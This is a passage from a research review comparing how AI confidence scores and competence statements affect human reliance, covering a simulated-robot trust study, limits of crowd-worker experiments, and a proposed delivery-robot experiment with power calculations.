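In earlier work by the same group, people had to come up with their own descriptions of the regions after seeing examples. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed significantly better than the rest. This suggests that ready-made descriptions could help many people, although those who worked out the regions may have been better at the task anyway.

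### A robot's confidence before a mission

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed tested what happens when a robot reports its chances of success in advance. They had 155 crowd workers guide a simulated robot across a grid. The workers could steer the robot, let it drive itself, or abort the mission at any time. Driving into a crater ended the mission in failure, and debris made the robot drift off course when it drove itself.

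Before some missions, the display showed one of five levels of confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the level came from an outcome assessment based on 100 simulated runs, while for others it was chosen at random. Everyone also did missions without seeing a confidence level.

People failed significantly less often when they had a genuine report than when they had none, but they also aborted more missions. Some of the avoided failures were therefore probably aborted missions, not successes. Aborting could still be the right choice under the payment rules, because participants started each mission with 5 points and lost 3 for aborting or all 5 for failing. If the only alternative was to let the robot drive, aborting was better when the chance of failure was above 60%. The analysis treated 904 missions as independent even though each person did several, so the evidence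 is somewhat weaker than the published significance level suggests.

Reported trust rose slightly, but not significantly, with genuine reports. People's behaviour changed much more. They did more of the driving when the report was "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot when it was "good" or "very good". They also tended to follow the random reports, so competence statements published without checking could mislead people.

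The robot reported a single graded confidence in the whole task, so the experiment tests the effect of advance warning more than the effect of naming the conditions in which the robot is likely to fail. A person who reads "bad confidence in navigating to the goal" has reason to be careful but doesn't learn that debris is the problem. Someone who knew that could let the robot drive on clear ground and take over near the debris. The study can't show whether people would use that extra detail.

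### Crowd workers, toy tasks and information overload

Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for testing whether people can understand a display, but they are a poor substitute for a dispatcher or a radiologist. A wrong decision costs them a few cents. They also know little about the task, which could make them rely more on the information they receive. Cabrera and colleagues expect that experts might notice an AI's failures more often and be less influenced by warnings. Experts could also reject a warning that conflicts with their experience, as some of the StarCraft players did.

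The tasks' simplicity favours descriptions of failure. In several experiments the researchers planted the failures, so they knew exactly which regions the system failed in and how often. Real developers have to estimate both from limited tests, and they will misidentify some regions. Other tasks put scores at a disadvantage. In the income experiment, for example, people knew too little to improve on the model even when its score was low.

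Confidence scores and competence statements can both overload people with information, but the risk is probably greater for competence statements because they are longer. Druce and colleagues abandoned their first version of the StarCraft experiment because nobody without a background in AI could learn enough about the AI's behaviour in an hour. Cabrera and colleagues kept their warnings short and limited them to two failure regions because people who see constant alerts begin to ignore them. None of these experiments tested a full competence statement, and the results for short warnings may not apply to a document of several pages.

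### The missing comparison

No experiment seems to have compared a calibrated score directly with a competence statement on the same task. The existing designs differ in what people received, when they received it, and whether it named a condition:

| Experiment | Information | When people saw it | Named a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Calibrated score | With each case | No |
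| Nizri and colleagues | Calibrated or uncalibrated score | With each case | No |
| Cabrera and colleagues | Accuracy on a type of case | With each case of that type | Yes |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Rules about when to rely on the AI | Mainly in training | Yes |
| Druce and colleagues | Explanations, replays and a confidence graph | Between games | Yes |
| *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* | Five-level confidence in the whole task | Before the task | No |

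Comparing the effects across rows can't show which kind of information works better, because the tasks, payments and measures of success all differ. Cabrera and colleagues' warnings also combine the two kinds. "20% accurate for this type of case", displayed next to a case, is close to a multicalibrated score with a label attached, so the experiment can't show whether the number or the label produced the effect.

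A direct test could use two simulated delivery robots with the same overall accuracy and equally well-calibrated scores. One would often fail in rain and the other in the dark. For each mission, participants would see a forecast, choose a robot, and accept or check its outputs one at a time, paying a small fee for each check. One group would know only the robots' overall accuracy. A second would see a score with each output, a third would have a competence statement for each robot, and a fourth would have both. The scores and statements should come from the same test runs, so that no group has better evidence than another.

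The statements should help people choose the right robot for the weather, and the scores should help them decide which outputs to check. People with scores might notice after a while that one robot's scores fall whenever it rains, as Bansal and colleagues' players worked out when Marvin failed. Researchers should therefore report early and late missions separately. Some missions should include a failure region that the statement omits, such as fog, and some statements should warn of a problem that doesn't exist. The main result should be what people earn after paying for checks and mistakes, since reported trust hardly changed in several experiments even when behaviour did.

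The groups would have to be larger than in most existing studies. The intervals Cabrera and colleagues report for hotel reviews suggest that the standard deviation of accuracy between people is about 11 percentage points. An experiment with 25 people in each group would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points between two groups. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 76 people in each group, or roughly 300 in all. A second round with working dispatchers would be harder to recruit for, but it would show whether people who already know how rain affects deliveries still benefit from reading about it.
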